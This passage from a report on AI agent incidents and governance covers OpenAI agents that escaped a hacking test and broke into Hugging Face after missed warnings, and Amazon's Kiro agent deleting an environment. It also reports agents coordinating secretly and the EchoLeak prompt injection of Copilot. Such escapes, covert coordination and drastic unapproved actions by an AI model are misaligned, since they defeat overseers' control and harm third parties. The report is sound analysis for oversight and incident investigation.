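If the clerk only restores the invoice, the customer is satisfied but the company learns nothing. Even if each step in passing on a warning works 80% of the time, the warning gets through only 41% of the time. Three warnings would raise the chance that at least one gets through to 79%, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If clerks don't know whom to tell, the third warning will probably get lost the same way as the first.

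Managers can also discourage reports without meaning to. A team with a target for fewer incidents can meet it by reporting fewer of them. When a company makes reporting easier and reported near misses rise, that is usually good news, provided accidents aren't rising too.

### OpenAI's three warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

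| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Step that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI hasn't said whom the team told | Probably passing it on |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test | Stopping the work |
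| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had gained administrator access to a server | They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July | Understanding |

The responders on 27 June had found the message board, but OpenAI reports that eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI "knew in late May", but it's more accurate to say that one team knew.

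Without the earlier history, the leaders saw a compromised server on 5 July and treated it much like any other break-in, by closing the route and revoking the credentials. Someone who knew what had happened in May and June would have seen agents repeatedly getting around their limits, and could have expected them to try again once the tests resumed.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its part in the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack three days later.

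### Allowing for hindsight

The on-call staff didn't have the hindsight that readers of this chronology have. A test of hacking skills naturally sets off alerts about hacking, so staff who traced an alert to such a test may have thought that explained it. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, stopping the test for each one would have made it impossible to finish.

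A fairer standard is whether staff saw something that broke a rule at the time, whatever happened afterwards. By that standard, staff should have acted on what they saw in May, because the agents had used the internet when they weren't allowed to. The June decision is harder to judge without knowing what the on-call staff had been told to expect from the test.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes only the milder wording.

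For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop. The company is also working out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The planned triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of both by the end of May.

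These rules would probably have brought the May observation to someone with authority. They might not have changed the June decision, because a responder who traces an alert to a legitimate test could still call it a false positive. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but an earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it were willing and able to act on it, and the test continued after a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June.

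### Blaming the user at Amazon and Meta

OpenAI blamed its own processes as well as its models. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, interrupted a cost-tracking service while using a role with broader permissions than the engineers expected. Amazon, by contrast, attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". But according to the Financial Times' sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment.

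Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their Amazon cloud bills, thinks Amazon sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect an AI product. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) points out that Amazon usually reports an ordinary outage in a terse notice. When the Financial Times linked outages to AI, Amazon published two corrections in three weeks. Quinn adds that mandatory peer review, one of Amazon's remedies, takes engineers' time, and that the company has laid off thousands of employees.

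The comparison is telling but doesn't establish Amazon's motive, because a company has more reason to reply to a newspaper story it considers false than to a routine outage that nobody disputes. Amazon also says it examines incidents through a process called Correction of Error, whether or not they affected customers, which is how a company should treat a near miss. But its public reply gives only the conclusion, so outsiders can't see how engineers weighed the agent's part in the event.

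Meta's comment on its forum incident is open to a similar objection. According to Information Age, the company said the incident wouldn't have happened "had the engineer… known better, or did other checks". A company can require other checks, but requiring people to know better is impossible, and staff usually look for advice on a technical forum because they don't know the answer. The comment would have been more useful if Meta had said what the engineer needed to know and where they could have found it.

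Employees may also make these errors under pressure from above. Information Age cites a Delinea Labs survey of 2,000 decision-makers, which found that 90% of organisations press IT staff to relax security controls so that agents can work unimpeded. Delinea sells access controls, so it benefits from this result. Even if the true figure is half that, many engineers who grant too much access are doing roughly what their managers asked.

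### Could the same error happen with any tool?

Whether Amazon is right that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem depends on which part of the problem it means:

chance of damage = chance that someone or something attempts a destructive action × chance that the role allows it

Amazon is right about the second part, because a role that permits deletion permits it for a person, a script or an agent. But the first part depends on the tool. Unlike a script, an agent chooses its own repair, and it may try one that nobody on the team had considered. An engineer could also delete the environment by hand, but would have to think of that repair and decide to go ahead.

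As an invented example, suppose a script, a group of engineers and an agent each make 10,000 repairs with the same role. The script attempts no destructive actions, the engineers attempt two and the agent attempts ten. The agent does five times as much damage as the engineers, even with the same permissions. In reality, agents could attempt fewer destructive actions than engineers, who mistype commands and get tired. Amazon could test its claim by comparing how often agents and engineers with the same role attempt destructive actions. Its public reply includes no such comparison, so the claim is true of the misconfigured role but unproven for the interruption.

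### What each label leads people to fix

If the Financial Times' account is accurate, the Kiro event was a human error, an access error and a model error at once. People argue over which of the three an incident was, as if only one answer could be right.

| Label | What went wrong | Likely fix | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | Engineers used a role without knowing how much it allowed | Training, or review by a colleague | The same role, ready for the next engineer |
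| Access error | The role let the agent delete the environment | A narrower role | An agent that may choose drastic repairs wherever it has the access |
| Model error | The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment instead of making a smaller repair | More training for the model, or a filter that blocks deletions | A role that other people and tools can misuse |

A company that settles on one label may stop after one fix. Information Age mentions reports that Amazon's developers had to take training after the Kiro incident, which fits the first label. A role with fewer permissions would usually do more, because it prevents the deletion whether the engineer is careless or the agent misbehaves. But it won't help when the task requires permission to delete.

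The label "model error" can also cover two different faults. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the model was confused, perhaps only trying to speed up the system, or was deliberately evading oversight. If it was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was evading oversight, it would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

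Finding the cause of an incident can take months. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic was still revising its explanation of its test incidents in September, after analysing the models' internal activity as well as what they had written. The first explanation called for fixing the test environment, but that wouldn't have made the models any less willing to risk harm to finish a task.

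### METR's 44 incidents

Counts of agent incidents differ mainly because their compilers count different things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, uses a narrow definition, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and other non-public information.

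METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests. From more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, it picked the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so nearly half of the whole list depends on what Anthropic chose to publish. Using the list to rank the four developers would penalise Anthropic for its openness.

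METR looks for dangerous behaviour, which may draw it towards dramatic cases. The list may also omit the worst incidents, since METR says it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies didn't catch or didn't report. METR also found that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But an incident in which an agent had done so would have been much less likely to reach METR.

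The definition also excludes honest mistakes. It wouldn't cover the Amazon tool that based its advice on an outdated wiki, even though an engineer who followed that advice contributed to an outage.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, and describes them as real-world failures of companies' AI systems. This definition depends on the harm, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. It would include PocketOS's deleted database but not a model that cheated in one of METR's tests without damaging anything, so adding Cyera's count to METR's would make no sense.

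Cyera sells software for protecting data and controlling agents, so a high incident count helps its business. Any collection of known cases also overrepresents visible damage. A company notices immediately when an agent deletes its database, but it may never learn that an agent showed salaries to the wrong employee.

### The 65% of organisations with an incident

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 65% of organisations in a survey commissioned by the vendor Token Security had an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In the same survey, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents. Respondents could report only the incidents they knew about, so the survey may have missed some involving unknown agents. They may also have disagreed about what counts as an incident, since one security team might record a blocked request that another would ignore.

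Even a perfectly accurate 65% wouldn't show how risky an agent is, because it counts organisations. If an organisation has n agents, and each has the same independent chance p of causing an incident in a year, then:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what p would have to be to produce 65%, if every organisation had the same number of agents.

| Agents in each organisation | Yearly chance of an incident per agent |
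| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The survey result is consistent with all three rows, although the agents in the first row are 100 times as risky as those in the last. The share of organisations with an incident could also rise while agents become safer. If every organisation went from 100 agents to 200, and the chance of an incident per agent fell by a quarter, that share would grow from 65% to 79%.

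METR's and Cyera's counts can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many agents or tasks the cases came from. Forty-four incidents in 1,000 tasks would be far more worrying than 44 in a billion. Calculating a rate requires defining an incident, choosing a fixed set of tasks and searching all of them. Anthropic did this with 141,006 test runs and still missed an incident that it found later.

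An ordinary company could do the same on a small scale by checking 500 randomly chosen agent tasks each month. If it found no incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That result would rule out very frequent failures but give little evidence about rare and disastrous ones.

### A framework for finding causes

A count also can't tell a company what to fix. Ezell and colleagues propose a method for working out why a particular incident happened, based on accident analysis in fields such as aviation. They sort possible causes into three groups:

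- System factors are choices that developers made earlier, such as how they trained the model, what they put in its system prompt and how they built the software around it.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, and include the user's request, the available tools and the information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's own performance, when it observes, understands, decides or acts. The researchers use these terms for visible behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

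Someone investigating the Kiro event would ask whether the agent's design encouraged drastic repairs, what the role allowed, and whether the agent misunderstood the environment or understood it and chose badly. They would need logs of the prompts, the agent's reasoning and its actions, as well as documentation of the system, details of the tools and credentials, and ideally access to the same version of the model.

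Public information is rarely enough to establish why an AI agent failed. Ezell and colleagues tried their method for analysing incidents on EchoLeak, a flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal private data. They couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

Companies may not have the evidence themselves. In the Delinea survey, 69% of US respondents and 59% of Australians said they could always or often explain what agents and other software accounts had just done with privileged access. Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete records for a limited period, or longer if someone needs to investigate, and they cite Anthropic's default of 30 days. A limited period works poorly for near misses, which often seem unimportant at first. Under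 a 30-day limit, a record from 26 May would have been deleted just before OpenAI's alert on 27 June.

The framework's main weakness is that it barely covers how staff respond to warnings. A widely used aviation scheme that the researchers cite has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, but the framework's own three groups have no obvious place for on-call staff who see an alert and let a test continue. An investigator should therefore also record who knew what on each date, and who had the authority to stop the work.

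### The case for independent investigators

The company that had the incident usually holds most of this evidence, and may have legal and commercial reasons to keep it private. After the Hugging Face breach, however, OpenAI gave more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at its offices without payment. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas media reports had commonly described an attempt to steal the answers.

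However, the investigators didn't examine the human decisions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, after staff had missed all three warnings, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The public account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Forlini adds that the company hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, which an investigator would need to judge whether the instructions contributed.

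METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. TechFeed reports that in September, Anthropic asked METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents.

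All of these arrangements need the company's consent. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI therefore want the United States to create a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes and can demand evidence. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the OpenAI incident. To protect companies, they would allow an investigation only after a clear trigger, limit it to the incident and shield some confidential information.

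Legal powers would solve the problem of consent but could make staff less candid. An engineer who let a test continue may say little if their answers could get them fired or help a prosecutor. Alabama's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena. A safety investigator would have to keep its work clearly separate from such cases, because it needs people to explain why a bad decision seemed reasonable when they made it.

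A federal body would also have time to investigate only a few serious incidents, so the company would have to investigate its own 2,600 wrongly cancelled invoices. It could at least choose someone from outside the billing team to lead the investigation, since the people who know most about the agent also built it, chose its role and postponed its review.

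## How organisations can govern the use of agents

Three people at the billing company made decisions about the invoice agent, but nobody was responsible for reviewing it as a whole. Governance means having standing rules on who may deploy an agent, how much access it gets, who is accountable for it and who can stop it.

The rules should start with whether the job needs an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to consider other ways of dealing with repetitive work, including getting rid of it. Some of the 40 invoices that fail each week lack a tax number. If the order form required one, those invoices would not fail, and the company might not need the agent.

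### A scheme for the invoice agent

Suppose the analyst still wants to build it. The table sets out an invented scheme for her company, based partly on official advice and partly on what other companies do. The last column shows whether software enforces each rule or somebody has to remember it.

| Rule | What it means for the invoice agent | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every agent is on a register with a named owner | The billing manager is the owner and has a named deputy | Software: only registered agents can get a credential |
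| The harm an agent could do sets its tier | A role that can edit three fields puts it in the middle tier | Software: the access system works out the tier from the role |
| Prototypes have a fast route | The analyst gets a test system with made-up customers the same day | Software: the test system can't reach live ones, and shuts down after 30 days |
| A live credential triggers a review | The agent can't touch real invoices until a reviewer has seen it | Software: the credential service waits for the review |
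| More users trigger a review | Opening the agent to the finance team needs a new check | Software: only listed accounts can use the agent |
| Real data triggers a review | The analyst asks before copying real invoices into the test system | Mostly memory, with an alert for large exports |
| A second person approves production access | Someone outside billing reads the role and the system prompt together | Software requires two accounts, but can't make anyone read |
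| Approval expires | The owner has to renew it after six months | Software: the credential stops working |
| Anyone can stop the agent | The clerk can halt it when the queue looks wrong | Software provides the button, but a person has to notice the problem |

Staff are most likely to forget rules at month-end, when they are busiest, so the company should enforce as many rules as it can through software. Anthropic, for example, is building controls that prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends.

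### Owners and the register

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, also recommends that one central system issue each agent's identity and track its permissions.

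This control misses an agent that runs under an employee's own login, because the billing system shows only the employee. If the analyst had pasted in her own token, the agent would have worked without appearing on the register. The company could forbid this, which works only if employees remember the rule, or look for accounts that make changes faster than a person could.

An agent's owner needs enough authority to switch it off and find people to do its work. That makes the billing manager a better choice than the analyst. But the manager gains most from a quick launch, and she postponed the original review, so she shouldn't be able to approve the agent's access herself. In the earlier HR example, nobody noticed when the only employee who understood the agent left in week 20. To prevent this, the system that closes a departing owner's accounts can also suspend their agents unless the deputy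 takes over.

Large organisations often split these duties. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting agent among the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the developers and the specialists who check each draft. Each check goes to people who know how to do it, but each group may assume that another has caught a problem. To address this, PwC keeps the use case owner accountable for ensuring suitable human oversight.

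### Tiers based on possible harm

Tiers let reviewers spend their time on the agents that could do the most damage. The billing company could use three.

| Tier | The worst the agent could do | What it has to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Damage made-up data on a test system | Automatic checks |
| Middle | Make a limited number of mistakes in live records that staff can reverse | A half-day review |
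| High | Move money, delete data, contact customers or reveal personal details | A two-day review |

An agent's tier has to depend on what its access allows, regardless of what its owner intends. The invoice agent belongs in the high tier if it has the administrator role, even though the analyst only wants it to correct tax numbers. It drops to the middle tier if its role only lets it edit three fields on up to 100 invoices per run. Building that narrower role still takes the administrator an afternoon, but it now saves a day and a half of review, so the team has a reason to ask for it.

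Tiers can also shorten the queue. Suppose the three-week wait arises because one reviewer spends a day on each of 15 agents. If nine are in the low tier, four in the middle and two in the high tier, the reviewer needs two days for the middle tier and four for the high tier. The queue takes six working days instead of 15, even though the two riskiest agents get twice as much review time as before.

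Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, uses a similar split for an agent that handles internal IT requests. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to production.

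Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate for any tier. The lowest tier includes password resets and access requests because staff can reverse them. That seems too generous, because a company can withdraw access given to the wrong person but can't undo what that person read in the meantime.

The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels that take account of their permissions and data as well as their independence. This matters because an agent that follows fixed steps can still do great damage if its permissions are too broad. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's system architects and may need testing.

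### What triggers a review, and what the reviewer does

Of the events that should have triggered a review of the HR agent, issuing a new credential is the easiest to control, because the service that issues credentials can block the request. The use of real data is the hardest to control, because anyone with permission to open customer records can usually copy them somewhere else.

IMDA adds other triggers, including a new model, a change to the agent's tools, odd behaviour and a change in the law. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refining a prompt. But a few words in a prompt can matter a lot, as the invoice agent's instruction to empty the queue did, so a reviewer should see any edit that changes what the agent may do or when it should stop. Spelling corrections can go through without review.

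A good review tries to make the agent fail. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested an assistant at City Developments Limited, a property company, using seven user accounts and four areas of business data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those users weren't allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users got. The same test would work well on a payroll assistant that might tell an employee what colleagues earn.

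To test the invoice agent, the reviewer could put an invoice that nobody can repair into the test system and see what the agent does with it. The analyst's test may have included such an invoice, since the agent repaired only 19 of the 20 faults she had planted. She reported the 19 repairs to her manager, but a reviewer would also have asked about the fault the agent did not repair.

The second approver needs a plain description of what the role permits, such as "can cancel any invoice, issue refunds and export the customer list". IMDA recommends keeping requests short and making the risk clear, and suggests asking approvers for a written justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. An approver who had to explain why correcting tax numbers requires the power to issue refunds would probably reject a request for the administrator role.

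### Expiry without surprises

Regular re-review lets the company remove access that the agent no longer uses. But an agent people depend on might stop on the day its approval lapses. The system could warn the owner a month ahead, then cut the agent to read-only access for a week before withdrawing its credential. During that week, the team would notice that invoices were no longer getting fixed, but nobody would lose data.

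If the second approver is on leave, the agent should wait. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the people who supervise it can't be reached. The team will complain about the delay, and the company can learn from those complaints that it needs another approver.

### Authority to stop an agent

Advice published by New Business recommends that, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, organisations decide who can stop it. It adds that these people should have both the power and an incentive to intervene.

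The billing company can safely let anyone stop the agent, because a false alarm costs little. Suppose it costs £200 for an analyst to spend Monday fixing invoices by hand, and £15 to sort out each duplicate bill. The accident with 2,600 invoices would then cost £39,000, so stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an accident is above about 0.5%, or 1% if half the invoices have already gone out. When the queue is 65 times its usual length, the chance is well above either figure. Restarting the agent should require both the owner and a reviewer.

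The stop button should withdraw the agent's credential, because a message to the agent might fail, as Summer Yue's did. Withdrawing the credential can leave a job half finished, for example with an invoice cancelled but not reissued, so the owner also needs a list of what the agent changed in its last run.

The clerk will hesitate if her manager blames her for false alarms. In the BCG experiment, a penalty for unnecessary requests made managers much less likely to ask for another review. She will also hesitate if nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over routine tasks, and recommends training to preserve them. For practice, the billing team could correct the invoices by hand one Monday in every eight.

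### What organisations have done so far

Several large organisations have announced measures of this kind, but few have published evidence that the measures reduced harm.

| Organisation and measure | Published result |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's cloud business: peer review for production access | None |
| Anthropic: recertifying its training environments | Flagged problems in over 10% of them |
| Anthropic: moving product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Most teams met their targets, which aren't public |
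| Dayos: tiers for IT requests | Lower licence costs, but no error rate |
| GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency: introducing coding agents in stages | Practical lessons, but no incident figures |

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic's recertification, because it found real faults, but the company can't say how much worse its models would have behaved without it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made peer review mandatory for production access after the interruption involving its agent Kiro. Amazon doesn't say in its statement what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who saw only the request might have known no more about the role than the engineers did.

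After outages at Amazon's retail business in March 2026, some reports said that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Amazon says this is false. It confirms only that it updated its internal guidance, which depends on engineers remembering it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* still presents extra reviews by senior engineers as the company's response, and draws a lesson from them. Having senior staff review critical changes may be sound advice, but Amazon's retail business is not a confirmed precedent for it.

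Anthropic made the largest known staffing change. In April 2026, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left their usual work on training models, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

This effort began before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems. Some of its results will last without anyone's attention. For example, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer accounts have permanent access to customer data. But Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the break-ins happened. A company's register should therefore include agents that suppliers run on its behalf.

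GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. At first, it allowed them only for its own employees, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now starting to extend them to other agencies, according to IMDA. GovTech found ordinary problems, such as faulty network settings, during the first stage, when few people depended on the agents.

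Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a reworked internal standard and stronger reviews before release. These process changes don't by themselves show that fewer products caused harm.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or be compromised without meaning any harm. On this view, the controls on a model's access must sit outside the model, no model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person must always be able to stop a model mid-task.

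This is an argument about design, and Nadella offers no data on how well it works. Microsoft also sells tools for managing agents' identities. Still, the advice fits the evidence on agents that exceeded their instructions. The comparison with employees has one weakness. Companies also restrain employees through pay, reputation and the threat of dismissal, none of which works on a model, so companies have to rely more on limiting its access.

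### Official guidance compared

Official advice agrees on the basics of access but differs in how fully it covers human approval and training. The table compares advice from four bodies. NIST is the US standards agency, and OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses.

| Body | Access | Human approval | Staff training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six national cyber agencies | The minimum for the task, with fresh credentials for high-impact actions | Designers or operators decide when an agent needs approval, never the agent | Build AI literacy, with little detail |
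| NIST (concept paper) | How agents identify themselves, what they may do and how systems log it | Not among the main topics | Not among the main topics |
| IMDA | The minimum for the task, and no more than the agent's user has | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with audits of the approvers | How agents fail, how to supervise them and how to keep manual skills |
| OWASP (*Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*) | Lists abuse of identity and privileges as a main risk | Lists misuse of people's trust in agents as a main risk | Can serve as teaching material |

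The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). One of the most useful recommendations from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is that agents have no way to write to their own logs, and that a person approve any request to delete those logs. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for approval points before higher-risk activities, and for actions that people can audit and reverse.

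The agencies and IMDA disagree about how much risk companies should accept. The agencies want companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work until standards mature, so the billing company's high tier would be empty for now. IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In one of its examples, agents at Bank of Singapore read clients' tax and property documents and draft memos on the source of the clients' wealth for staff to check. This work is sensitive, even though the agents make no decisions.

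The agencies' position is safer, but IMDA's advice is more practical for the many companies that already use agents for sensitive work and are unlikely to stop. A company that isn't sure it can supervise an agent well should follow the agencies' advice.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Public comments on its concept paper closed on 2 April 2026, and IDMWORKS, an identity management consultancy, expects the outcome to become one of the main US federal models for governing companies' agents. The paper concentrates on identity and access, so a company that relied on it alone would still need its own rules on approval and training.

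IMDA's advice on training is the most specific. It wants supervisors to learn common ways that agents fail, such as relying on outdated policies. The recruitment software company X0PA teaches users that its agents may misread unusual career paths. This approach is promising because specific warnings have seemed more useful than general ones in experiments, but X0PA hasn't reported whether its training helps users catch more mistakes.

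### What the law requires

Most of the new AI laws in the United States don't apply to ordinary companies that use agents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply only to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act also covers companies that use AI, but its strictest duties for them apply only to certain uses and haven't taken effect yet.

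| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, and organisations that use the systems | Human oversight, monitoring and logs | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers only | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
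| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers only | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers only | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They cover AI that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, among other uses. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people supervising them can override or stop them and can stay aware of automation bias.

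Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, suspend it if it poses a serious risk, and tell workers before using it on them. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control those logs.

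The invoice agent almost certainly falls outside the high-risk list, because it corrects bills. An HR agent that answers questions about holidays probably does too. If the HR department later used it to rank job applicants, the agent would probably come under the rules, so a new purpose should trigger a review just as new data does. Contract and data protection law apply in any case, so a company can't escape responsibility for a leaked customer list by saying that an agent sent it.

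SB 53 matters to AI laboratories as users of agents as well as developers. Large developers' frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law counts only risks of very large harm as catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that deletes a database or exposes staff records would usually cause far less harm than that.

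According to The Paypers, the RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. Such audits might help a company that buys an agent judge the model's developer, but they won't show whether the company has given the agent too much access.

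### Do approvals slow work too much?

A three-week wait for review costs the billing company about £600 if the analyst spends three more Mondays fixing invoices by hand. The review is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of the £39,000 accident by more than 1.5 percentage points. Even a slow review is probably worthwhile for this agent.

For a more valuable agent that saved £20,000 a week, the same three-week wait would cost £60,000, and its owner would have good reason to object. Where possible, the company should keep the review and shorten the wait, for example by using that money to pay for a second reviewer. It could also give the agent read-only access in the meantime.

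Slow approvals may also push staff towards unapproved tools. GovTech found that its process for connecting agents to outside tools was too much trouble, because developers had to set up complex software on their own machines. IMDA reports that GovTech switched to protections built into the coding tools and let developers run some commands in a sandbox without asking for approval each time.

That is better than reminding staff of the rules again, but GovTech hasn't shown that it reduced the use of unapproved tools. A company could test this by counting unregistered agents before and after it opens a faster route. It could also give staff a month to register existing agents without punishment, since people who expect trouble are likely to keep quiet.

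### Keeping sign-offs meaningful

A second approver can start approving requests as a formality, as users who approve nearly every prompt have done. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very fast responses may mean they aren't checking carefully. But a low override rate, like a high approval rate, can also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, and experienced reviewers are often quick.

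Planted errors are a better test. Each month, the company could add one bad request for production access to the queue, such as a request from a meeting-notes agent for permission to delete customer records. If an approver refused nine of the 12 planted requests in a year, their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The test is therefore too imprecise to rank approvers, but it would expose someone who approves everything. The planted requests must not lead to real access, and approvers should know in advance that the company uses them.

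The company should also limit how many requests each approver gets, because an approver who had to sign off every change to every prototype would soon stop reading the requests. If only middle- and high-tier agents need a second person's approval, the example queue would require six careful decisions, one for each such agent.

### Pairing targets for AI use with time for checking

A manager who sets a target for AI use should also set aside time to check the extra work. Suppose the invoice agent saves the analyst seven hours every Monday, but someone needs one hour to check its changes. The real saving is six hours. If the manager fills all seven with tasks that have deadlines, those tasks will usually get done instead of the check.

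net time saved = time the agent saves − time spent checking − time spent repairing mistakes

A target based on this figure would be better than one based on how often staff use AI, because nobody could meet it by giving agents pointless tasks. A team could still raise its figure by skipping checks, at least until the mistakes came to light, so organisations should fix the hours for checking in advance. The review targets that He and colleagues recommend have the same purpose.

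Nobody seems to have tested whether pairing the two reduces harm. The evidence that more time helps people judge a single piece of work is also mixed, as the pathology experiment showed. The case for protected time is stronger when a team has more to read than it has time for.
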